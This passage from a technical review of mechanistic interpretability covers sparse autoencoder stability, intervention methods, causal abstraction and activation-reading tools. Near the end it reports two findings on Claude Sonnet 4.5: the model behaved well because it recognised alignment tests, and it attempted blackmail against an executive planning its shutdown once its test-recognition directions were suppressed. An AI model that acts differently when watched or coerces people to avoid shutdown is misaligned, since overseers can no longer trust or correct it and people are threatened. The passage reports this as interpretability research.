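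A whole set of directions can fail in this way. The directions (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (2, 2, −1)/3 are perpendicular to one another, and none has a cosine similarity above 0.667 with any axis. Under the matching rule, this set and the set of axes would have nothing in common. But if negative strengths are allowed, either set can rebuild any activation in the space. If activations are also spread evenly in every direction, sparsity gives no reason to prefer one set to the other.

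Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. They computed the main directions of the space spanned by one run's rarely recurring entries. These directions accounted for other runs' rarely recurring entries nearly as well as for that run's own. They also tested the mechanism on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 features from nearly every seed, but an entry for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

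However, the shared space in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. By one measure, it has about 60% as many dimensions as the activations, so a randomly chosen space of that size would already capture about 60% of a typical direction's squared length. The runs did better than this random baseline, but an analyst would struggle to interpret such a large space as one part. The researchers also acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable entry arises this way.

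Packing many directions into a shared space could also produce false matches, where a direction in a second run passes the 0.7 rule without being the same feature. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) checked this in a small Pythia model in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. Matched entries were active on mostly the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. The correlation with the second-best match was no more than 0.03, so most of the matches seem genuine.

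Entries with close neighbours in their own dictionary recurred most often, although the researchers had expected isolated directions to. Using the closeness of neighbours and five other measurements from a single run, they could rank a recurring entry above a non-recurring one 87% of the time, which could spare others much of the retraining. Recurrence also depended heavily on how many entries were allowed to be active at once. With 64 active entries per token, 64% of the dictionary recurred in all three runs. With 256, only 3.4% did, partly because most entries were hardly ever active.

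### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two entries can add the same direction at different times, so removing them may affect a model differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into lists of numbers. Li removed one entry's contribution at a layer, ran the later layers, and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the entry's match from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. For example, a second change in the same direction as the first but half as large would just pass.

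| Model and layer | Pairs that passed | Pairs that passed among close matches |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 70% | 89% |

A pair counted as a close match only if its directions and the weights that detect them both had cosine similarities above 0.7. No pair met this standard when Li shuffled the partners or used a second dictionary with random directions, so close matches were rarely accidental. But in a substantial share of close matches, the two members had different effects, especially in the earlier layer.

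Li also tried replacing the match with a weighted sum of the contributions from every entry in the second dictionary. If unmatched entries were just mixtures of the other run's entries, this should often have reproduced their effects. In each setting, it worked for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 pairs without a close match. His results come from vision models, so they don't contradict those from GPT-2. They suggest that two dictionaries may span the same space but divide up the inputs differently, which comparing subspaces would miss.

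### Conditions for a unique answer

Under some conditions, different runs must give nearly the same answer. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to find almost the same directions and assign them almost the same strengths. The order and sign of the entries may differ.

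They prove that, with some dictionaries, two SAEs can agree on the directions and rebuild the activations equally well while using different entries on the same input. The earlier example of three colours in a plane had the same problem.

They also prove that two SAEs must nearly agree on both directions and strengths if four conditions hold:

1. Both SAEs rebuild almost every activation with little error.
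2. The entries active on any two inputs, taken together, are close to perpendicular. Formally, if D is the dictionary, every list of strengths z that uses only those entries must satisfy (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖², where a smaller δ means that they are closer to perpendicular.
3. Entries occur in varied combinations. For example, no two entries always occur together.
4. The strengths in each combination vary over a continuous range rather than taking a few fixed values.

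The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The three colours violate the second condition. When all three are on at full strength, ‖z‖² is 3 but the activation is zero, so δ would have to be at least 1. The third condition would fail if all red things were square and all square things were red, because we could not tell from the data whether "red" and "square" were one feature or two.

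The theorem describes real models less well than artificial data. On the easiest artificial data, the researchers' most elaborate SAE produced dictionaries with an average cosine similarity of 0.999 between runs. On a Pythia model, the similarity fell to 0.797, slightly below the 0.813 for a standard TopK SAE. The reconstruction error was also much larger, at 0.148 compared with 0.001 on the artificial data, so the Pythia result was far from meeting the first condition. A simpler change, allowing negative strengths, raised the similarity to 0.873. Even perfect agreement between runs would show only that the method is consistent, not that the model uses the dictionary entries.

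### Changing the size of the dictionary

Runs can also agree because they share a bias. A sparsity penalty may lead to a combined "red square" entry with every seed. Changing the dictionary's size can reveal this, because a small dictionary may have room for separate colours and shapes but not for every combination.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries. They added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some entries improved the reconstruction, which suggests that the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others made it worse by duplicating information already there. In the dictionary of 1,536 entries, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the 768-entry dictionary.

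The researchers then trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries, to see whether these were built from simpler ones. This second SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four for each direction. It broke the direction for Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. Given only the descriptions of the simpler entries, a language model picked the correct original direction from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

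These results are evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries approach one ideal set of features. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size to suit the task, because small dictionaries miss some features and large ones contain entries that an analyst can divide further. But the second SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the original directions, so the Einstein entry may contain something that its simpler parts don't capture.

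### Running the method on an untrained model

A method that finds plausible features in a network with random weights may be finding patterns in the text rather than anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of matching mean and variance. A language model described 100 entries from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the entry.

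The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more in the smallest. A further control gave each token a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. One likely reason the random networks scored higher than this control is that they still process repeated occurrences of a word in similar ways, which is enough for an SAE to find an entry for that word.

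Entries from later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens than entries from the random models, which mostly responded to one token or a few. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same tendency after shuffling a one-layer model's weights. An average score for how well descriptions of the entries work can hide this difference, so a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

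Retraining SAEs can reveal problems that scoring the descriptions of their entries does not. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of entries that nearly always recurred across retraining runs fell sharply, although descriptions of the entries could still score highly.

### Whether there is one true decomposition

Some researchers treat these disagreements as failures to find a model's true parts. Nelson and colleagues argue that if a model has a true mechanism and two SAEs suggest different ones, the SAEs can't both be right. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true decomposition. They favour explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several overlapping models for different purposes. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

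The results on dictionary size partly support the pluralists. An analyst might reasonably want one entry for Einstein when studying how a model recalls biographies, and separate entries for science and Germany when studying how it groups people. But a dictionary with no entry for "make sure" may be incomplete, and a pluralist can also count that as a fault.

Disagreement between seeds is harder for pluralists to explain, because two runs with the same settings serve the same purpose at the same level of detail. Méloux and colleagues also deliberately kept the purpose and the method of simplification fixed. A pluralist could answer that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. This reply works when two dictionaries are different axes for the same space, but someone looking for true parts could equally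 say that the space is the true part.

The dictionary entries that recur in nearly every run are evidence that models have some structure that a method can find. They account for most of what an SAE recovers from GPT-2, and they largely disappear when the model's weights are random. This structure may rule out many decompositions and still leave more than one.

If two decompositions predict the same result for every intervention, choosing between them is a matter of convenience. If their predictions differ, an experiment can rule out at least one of them, and by Williams and colleagues' standard a pluralist should accept the result. In the made-up XOR network, one explanation credits only the first pair of units and another credits only the second. Each predicts that the network will fail if the pair it credits is removed. The network would keep working whichever pair was removed, so both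 explanations are wrong.

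## Testing by intervention whether the model uses a candidate

A feature can reappear in every retrained dictionary without having any role in the model, because later parts of the model may not use the information it carries. Researchers usually test whether activations carry information about a property of the input by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry that information. To test whether the model uses this information, researchers have to change the activations and see what the model does.

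### Why decoding isn't enough

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) points out that a probe more complex than the model's later layers may extract information that those layers can't. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes, which compute little more than a weighted sum.

Even a linear probe may detect something that merely accompanies the property. Yetman describes work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activations of LLaMA, a language model. The probes' accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. This could happen if, for example, a probe detected only whether words usually go together. It would correctly label "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is in Japan" false, but it would also label "Paris is not in France" true and "Paris is not in Japan"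 false, getting both negations wrong.

A simple probe may detect the right property using a direction that nothing in the model uses. In the earlier two-unit network, an observer could work out an object's colour from the sum of the two units' activities even when the only downstream unit received input just from unit 1.

### Turning criteria into tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a model's activations represent a property, and a test for each:

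1. Information: the activations carry information about the property. The test is whether a probe can predict it.
2. Use: the model uses that information for its task. The test is to reduce the information, leave everything else alone, and check whether performance gets worse in the expected way.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property. The test is to find a mistake, correct the information, and check whether the output improves.

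For the second test, the intervention should make every plausible probe for the property less certain, because nobody knows how the later layers extract the information. It should also leave probes for other properties almost unaffected. The model's output should then change in the expected way. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If a researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular, the two probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model instead switches to "was", it may do worse at the task, but this isn't evidence that the activations represented number.

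To illustrate the third test, Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. It might do so because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to judge the sentence grammatical.

No experiment can check every probe or every other property, so Harding treats these tests as ideals that real experiments approximate. One practical safeguard is to compare the intervention's effects with those of random changes of the same size.

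Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to be a representation: the state carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a causal part in the behaviour. If a simple probe succeeds, that is evidence for the first two conditions, because later layers could compute whatever the probe computes. Interventions test the other two. The conditions aren't tied to one task, since a representation such as a map of Toronto should help to explain trips between any two points in the city.

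Yetman does not make misrepresentation a criterion for representation, partly because inaccurate representations can still support success. A map that is correct only about Toronto's highways may work perfectly well for a driver who stays on them. The 2024 paper *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* also finds the criterion redundant for its purposes, though it adds requirements of coherence and uniformity that are specific to beliefs. Correcting an error is still a good test of whether the model uses a candidate, because many kinds of damage make a model worse but few arbitrary changes would repair a particular mistake.

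### Ablation, patching and steering

The next table shows what the main interventions change in the network with coloured shapes, where the sum of the two units gives the colour and their difference gives the shape. Each intervention starts from a red square and changes only the activity along (1, 1)/√2, the candidate direction for colour.

| Intervention | New state | Sum (colour) | Difference (shape) |
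|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Ablate the direction | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Patch it from a blue circle | (0, −2) | −2 | 2 |
| Steer by adding (−5, −5) | (−3, −5) | −8 | 2 |

In ablation, researchers remove the candidate and compare the output with that of the intact model. If removing a direction makes the network sort colours at random but still recognise shapes, the network probably used that direction for colour. A lack of effect is weaker evidence, because later parts may compensate or the output may have had two sufficient causes. Yetman compares the case of two causes to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike, where preventing only one would not have saved the house. A positive result can also mislead, because ablation may put the network in a state it never normally reaches, such as (1, −1), which no coloured shape produces.

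Activation patching copies part of the activation from one input, A, into a run on another input, B. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the formula for a direction v of length one:

patched activation = activation on B + (p_A − p_B)v

p_A and p_B are how far the two activations lie along v. The baseline is the unpatched run on B. If patching from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", the patched part seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are. Such a change is more specific evidence than a fall in performance. In the table, patching produces exactly the state of a blue square. A patch may have no effect because the part isn't used, because A and B don't differ along v, or because another part carries the same information.

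In steering, researchers add a chosen amount of a direction to the activation, or hold a feature at a fixed strength, and compare the model's behaviour before and after. A change in behaviour that fits the proposed content supports the proposal. If nothing changes, the feature may have no role, the intervention may have been too weak, or the prompt may have been irrelevant to the feature. A very strong intervention can put the network in a state far outside its usual range. The state (−3, −5), for example, is four times as blue as any object the network has seen, so the network's response there may be poor evidence of its ordinary behaviour.

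### Switching a feature on without its usual input

Steering is close to a test for Clark's strong stand-ins, which can guide appropriate behaviour when the thing they represent is absent. If a feature represents a bridge, switching it on when the text doesn't mention one should make the model behave as if the bridge were relevant.

Templeton and colleagues intervened on features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Yetman recounts that raising the Golden Gate Bridge feature to about ten times its normal strength made the model mention the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't, and even claim to be the bridge. The model normally named physics as the most interesting science, but it named neuroscience when researchers strengthened a feature for brain sciences.

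Othello-GPT provides a stricter test than the Golden Gate example, where the feature could pass just by promoting words about the bridge. Li and colleagues trained this small model to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. At best, 99.99% of its moves were legal. A version trained without a quarter of the possible games did almost as well on standard games, so the model hadn't simply memorised sequences. Nanda and colleagues then used a linear probe to find directions for whether each square held the current player's piece, the opponent's piece or nothing. When they changed a square's owner inside the model, its predicted moves fitted the altered board. Changing one square has different consequences in different positions, so a direction that only promoted a particular move would probably fail this test.

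However, the researchers switched these features on themselves. A strong stand-in should also become active without intervention, as when a person imagines a house they used to live in. The Texas feature in the earlier attribution graph comes closer to this, because it was active on a prompt that mentioned Dallas but not Texas. Steering also can't identify a feature's content very precisely. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for San Francisco landmarks might have similar effects on most prompts. And steering doesn't establish that the model uses the direction in normal operation, since the intervention may affect the output through a pathway that is usually inactive.

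### How a patch can mislead

The same problem affects patching. Suppose a model has the state (a, b), where a is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The second number, b, is always 0, and the model outputs b. The state carries perfect information about the concept, but the output doesn't depend on a.

Now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2 from an input with the concept into one without it. The first activation is (1, 0), so p_A is 1/√2. The second is (−1, 0), so p_B is −1/√2. The difference is √2, and multiplying it by v gives (1, 1). The patched state is therefore

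(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output moves from 0 to 1 even though the model doesn't use the concept, because v mixes a direction that tracks the concept but doesn't affect the output with one that affects the output but doesn't normally vary. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction "disconnected" and the second "dormant". Ablating v would also wrongly suggest that the model uses the concept, since it would turn (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and move the output to −0.5.

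The control is to patch the whole state, which gives (1, 0) and leaves the output at 0. If patching along one direction has a large effect but patching the entire component has none, the direction may be an illusion of this kind. Patching a and b separately confirms the illusion here, because neither patch changes the output.

The control has its own weakness. Patching along (1, −1)/√2 moves the output to −1, so the example can also be described as two directions whose effects cancel. A real model might contain two working parts that cancel like this. Makelov and colleagues consider this an unlikely general explanation, because such pairs should appear in nearly every block of ordinary units between two components that communicate a feature.

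A block can have many disconnected directions. If a block of 4,000 units writes to a list of 1,000 numbers, at least 3,000 dimensions of its activity have no effect on what it writes. In a task about who gave something to whom, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one block that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the block contributed very little. Patching can also succeed, since they found another direction for the same information that passed further tests of its role. They argue that patching is less prone to this illusion in the residual stream.

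The illusion also affects claims about where a model stores facts. Patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one change to the weights. An edit may therefore change a model's answer by activating a dormant pathway, even if the edited weights never stored the fact.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

The interventions so far test one candidate at a time, while causal abstraction tests a whole proposed algorithm, including how its parts combine. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm. The paper also notes that any circuit trivially satisfies this condition as an abstraction of itself, so an interpretation must be simpler than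 the network to be useful.

For example, a network might be given two pairs of items and have to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm checks whether the items in each pair match and then compares the two results.

| Input | Left pair matches? | Right pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A A B C | Yes | No | No |
| D E F F | No | Yes | No |
| First input, with the left comparison from the second | No | No | Yes |

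Both original answers are "no", but the algorithm predicts "yes" after the swap. If the researcher had copied a part of the network that held only the final answer, the output would have stayed "no".

Other swaps can distinguish this algorithm from one that only stores the first item. If the second input is D D F F, copying its left comparison into A A B C leaves the answer at "no", because the left pair matches in both inputs. Copying its first item instead gives D A B C, where neither pair matches, so the answer becomes "yes".

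Researchers seldom know which part of a network to swap. Distributed alignment search looks for it in five steps:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and how many dimensions to reserve for each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Rotate the layer's activation space, so that each new coordinate mixes many units.
3. Take pairs of inputs, copy the reserved coordinates from one run into the other, rotate back, and run the remaining layers.
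4. Adjust the rotation, leaving the network's weights fixed, until the outputs match the algorithm's predictions.
5. Count how often they match on new pairs.

The last figure is the interchange-intervention accuracy. A high score means the chosen coordinates behave like the algorithm's variables under these swaps. A low score may mean the algorithm is wrong, but the variable could also be in another layer, need more dimensions or lie along a curve.

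*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement doesn't by itself establish where the network represents each variable. Constructive causal abstraction, a stricter version of causal abstraction, gives every variable its own block of the network's variables, with no overlap. Distributed alignment search imposes this condition after the rotation, so a variable can have its own coordinates while sharing units with other variables.

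### When almost any algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map, not just a rotation, so a researcher could use one that bends activation space in complicated ways. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that with no restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, given a few further assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible answer.

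Roughly, if every activation identifies its input, a flexible enough map can look up what the algorithm would do with that input. After a swap, it can then return an activation that makes the network give the required answer. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network supplies only a record of the input and a way to produce answers.

The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used a small three-layer network for the four-item task. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the comparisons are harder to find there. With a flexible nonlinear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even when the network's weights were random.

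They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The prompts introduced two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ended with "Kristi gave it to", so the correct answer was "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one inner variable, the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, and the match was perfect when the weights were random.

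In practice, accuracy stayed at around 50% for an algorithm that stored the first of the four items, probably because the map wasn't powerful enough. But researchers can't learn much about the network from a method that fails only when its map is too weak.

### Restricting the map and testing new cases

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which suit the weighted sums the next layer computes. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps approached a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, whereas the most complex nonlinear map matched throughout training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't formally justify preferring the linear result. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task.

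Restricting probes to linear ones can lead researchers to a better account of what a model represents. Researchers first probed Othello-GPT for black and white pieces, and only nonlinear probes succeeded. Linear probes worked when they were trained to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's. The same black piece belongs to the current player on one turn and the opponent on the next, so a weighted sum of the "mine" and "yours" signals can't give its colour on every turn. But the restriction would also exclude any variable that a model stores nonlinearly.

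Linear maps are not always safe either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

This can happen in a made-up model whose state is (g, n), where g is −1 for a feminine subject and 1 for a masculine one, n is −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and the verb depends only on n. Suppose a linear map replaces these coordinates with u = g and w = n − 2g. A feminine singular subject has u = −1 and w = 1. If a researcher copies u = 1 from a masculine subject and keeps w at 1, converting back gives n = w + 2u = 3. The verb becomes plural because the map mixes gender into w, so changing u while holding w fixed also changes n.

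A pure rotation limits this damage. In the same model, patching one rotated coordinate between subjects who differ only in gender can shift n by at most 1, which is half the distance from singular to plural. However, *Parasite Features* also reports that rotations fail to find meaningful representations in some tasks. Those tasks need more flexible maps, and each extra degree of freedom can also help construct a false variable.

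Another reply is to require the map to generalise. Sutter and colleagues found that their maps worked on new test examples but failed on examples with entirely new names. Ordinary held-out examples are therefore too easy a test. The proposed algorithm concerns the order of the names, so a map that correctly identifies the algorithm's variable should also work for new names. As with SAEs, a copy of the network with random weights is a useful control.

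Researchers can also compare a patch with an ordinary change to the input. In the made-up model, replacing a feminine subject with a masculine one leaves n at −1 and the verb singular, but copying u makes the verb plural. If the patch changed only gender, the verb should stay singular in both cases.

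## Deciding whether an interpretability task needs a decomposition

Some interpretability tasks may not need a decomposition, which has to divide a network into parts that together account for its behaviour. Choosing those parts, checking that they recur and testing them by intervention takes a great deal of work. An analyst who only wants to know whether a model has detected that it is being tested needs one reliable signal, and can leave the rest of the network unexplained.

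### Why reverse engineering needs parts

The usual argument for decomposition starts from the fact that a network can be in too many states to test each one. If an analyst tries a high and a low value along each of 100 directions in a layer, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. But if each direction has the same effect whatever the others are doing, 200 tests are enough. If the directions also interact in pairs, four tests for each of the 4,950 pairs come to 19,800, which is still manageable. This is largely why Elhage and colleagues think decomposability matters so much.

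The saving disappears if the effect of each part depends on all the others. So the argument shows that reverse engineering needs parts that an analyst can study in relative isolation, but not that networks have such parts. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the choice of parts as unsolved. Williams and colleagues quote them describing the aim as "carving neural networks at their joints" and hoping that monitoring internal representations could help to detect sabotage before a model's release. It isn't obvious that the second aim depends on the first, since monitoring might require finding only one division between parts.

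### Probes and steering vectors

Linear probes need labelled examples, but a steering vector can come from just two prompts. If a model's activation is (3, 1, 2) on a prompt that is obviously a test and (1, 1, 2) on a similar prompt that isn't, the difference, (2, 0, 0), is a candidate direction for recognising tests. The analyst doesn't have to know what the other two numbers represent.

Anthropic used this approach before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its existing alignment tests had found no misbehaviour, but the model often recognised the tests and behaved well because of it. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind point out that the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and that SAEs did no better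 despite years of investment. They also warn that it is hard to tell whether such an intervention reveals behaviour the model was hiding or causes the behaviour as a side effect.

The team had expected SAEs to improve probes. They reasoned that a probe that reads a few interpretable SAE entries, rather than the whole activation, would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples, and so would work better on unfamiliar inputs. This turned out to be mostly false. One possible explanation is that an SAE computes its entries from the activation, so they can't contain information the activation lacks, and may lose some. An SAE can therefore help a probe only by putting the information in a better form.

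AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, gave similar results for a wider range of methods. Prompting the model was the best way to steer it, and directions computed from labelled examples were among the best at detecting concepts. SAEs weren't competitive at either task.

These comparisons count against current SAEs more than against decomposition in general, since SAEs leave out part of each activation and vary between runs. The comparisons also used tasks where researchers already knew which concept they wanted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still recommends SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for, such as features for whether a model knows about a particular person. Once researchers know what to study, the team thinks collecting examples of it usually works better.

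### Whether to give up on full reverse engineering

Nanda's team now judges its work by success on practical tasks and tries the simplest methods first. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes". The team sees full reverse engineering as one bet among several and thinks an additional researcher would probably achieve more elsewhere, but it doesn't claim that full reverse engineering is impossible. The obstacles it lists include superposition, self-repair, and the error that remains when SAEs reconstruct activations.

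One reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, especially before developing them. This is a fair point about science, but it doesn't show that decomposing networks would be such a discovery. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability methods judged against simpler ones on practical metrics will survive because they score well, whether or not they produce any understanding. The team answers that a practical task can itself test understanding, for example by asking researchers to find a goal that someone else has hidden in a model.

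In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticise mechanistic interpretability as reductionist. They would rather start with high-level patterns in a model than build up from small mechanisms. Williams and colleagues reply that mechanistic explanations can work at any level and don't have to favour the smallest parts.

The reply addresses the charge of reductionism, but not the practical worry that the parts might be too numerous or too entangled at every level. However, a direction that represents honesty or danger is also a part of the network's activity, so the high-level approach still uses parts, though not a complete set of them.

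Some theories of neural networks don't divide a trained model into parts. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* for a theory of training that predicts coarse statistics, such as how a model's average performance changes with its size. They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two to support each other. It is hard to predict from average performance what a model will do on a particular prompt, so someone investigating one strange answer would still need mechanistic interpretability.

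### Describing activations in words

Another way to avoid choosing parts is to train a language model to describe a whole activation in ordinary prose. Some of these models, called activation oracles, learn by answering questions about activations whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train without known answers by using two language models. One turns an activation h into text, and the other turns the text back into an estimate ĥ. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². After training, the texts let the second model recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

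The method has already helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to training examples where someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In another test, the model was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time.

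However, the training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true. Suppose the first model described every text about dogs as a recipe and every recipe as a text about dogs. The second model could learn to undo the swap, and the reconstruction would be just as good.

*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version of this on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model. Before the main training, both halves of the autoencoder learn from descriptions that Claude writes. When Claude was told to write false ones, the finished autoencoder still recovered 68% of the variance, against 70% for the ordinary version, although another model rated 99.3% of its claims implausible. Even in the ordinary version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training. Some of the false descriptions still correctly quoted the last word of the text, which seems to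 account for much of the reconstruction. An autoencoder that learned from only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the end of the text, recovered 67%.

About 64% of the claims that Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made about a text's theme were plausible, compared with only 28% of its claims about particular entities and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and check them by other means. The descriptions are useful for suggesting hypotheses, but they are not reliable enough to support conclusions on their own.

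*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that a reader can't trace a claim in the description to the part of the activation that produced it. Researchers can partly address this by editing the description and steering with the difference, which turns the claim into a direction they can test, but they are then looking for a part of the activation again.

### Reading the words a model is disposed to say

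Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, analyse a small part of each activation and leave the rest alone. They measured how a slight change to a token's activation at one layer, h_t, would change the model's final activation at that token and each later one, h_final,t′. They then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t

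Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the weights the model uses to choose its next token, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Words with high scores are the ones the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The averaging separates an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word from its effect in one particular prompt. The method also gives each word its own direction, so researchers can add, remove or swap these directions inside the model.

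When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" scored highly just before the answer. Replacing the soccer direction with the rugby direction made the model answer "Rugby". Gurnee and colleagues divided each concept's activation into a part built from 16 word directions and a remainder, to find out how much of the concept's representation this effect depends on. The first part typically held only 6% or 7% of the variance. Swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap of the remainder.

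Using word directions to read activations leaves most of each activation unanalysed. About 25 word directions are usually active at once, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variance. Most sparse autoencoder (SAE) features lie outside the part these directions explain, and many of those features handle grammar and bookkeeping. The method also misses concepts that have no single-token name, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its readings.

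The part of the activity that word directions don't capture still affects behaviour. Models can use the length of a line to decide when to break it without that number appearing among the high-scoring words, though it does appear if the task requires the model to report it. Removing the ten strongest word directions at each of many layers brought accuracy on multi-step reasoning questions close to zero, but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or the classification of reviews as positive or negative. The part with word directions therefore seems to matter for flexible reasoning, while many routine tasks can proceed without it.

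### Contents and attitudes

Someone auditing a model wants to know what it believes and intends, which a list of active concepts may not show. In 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed "propositional interpretability", which means interpreting AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. These are states such as believing that a house is on fire or wanting it to be on fire.

Attributing a belief to a model doesn't require finding a separate part that stores it. Most people believe that no whale has ever lived in a teapot, but presumably they hadn't stored that belief anywhere before someone asked. An analyst could say that a model believes something because of the way many of its states work together, even if no single component stores the belief. This would avoid the difficulty Ramsey, Stich and Garon raised about separate beliefs, since it would no longer matter whether each has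 its own weights. But it would make the attribution harder to test, because there is no single part to remove.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows why attitudes matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Words such as "leverage" and "blackmail" scored highly before it responded. The researchers take this to show that the model was considering coercion, but the same words could be active in a model that had merely noticed the opportunity and would never take it. The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" were also active, and when the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The list of words gave the researchers a hypothesis, but they needed an intervention to find out that the model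 held back partly because it recognised the scenario as a test.

### What each task needs

The need for a decomposition depends on how much of the model the task concerns.

| Task | What the analyst needs | What a decomposition could add |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting one known property | A probe, and test examples unlike those it learned from | Little so far |
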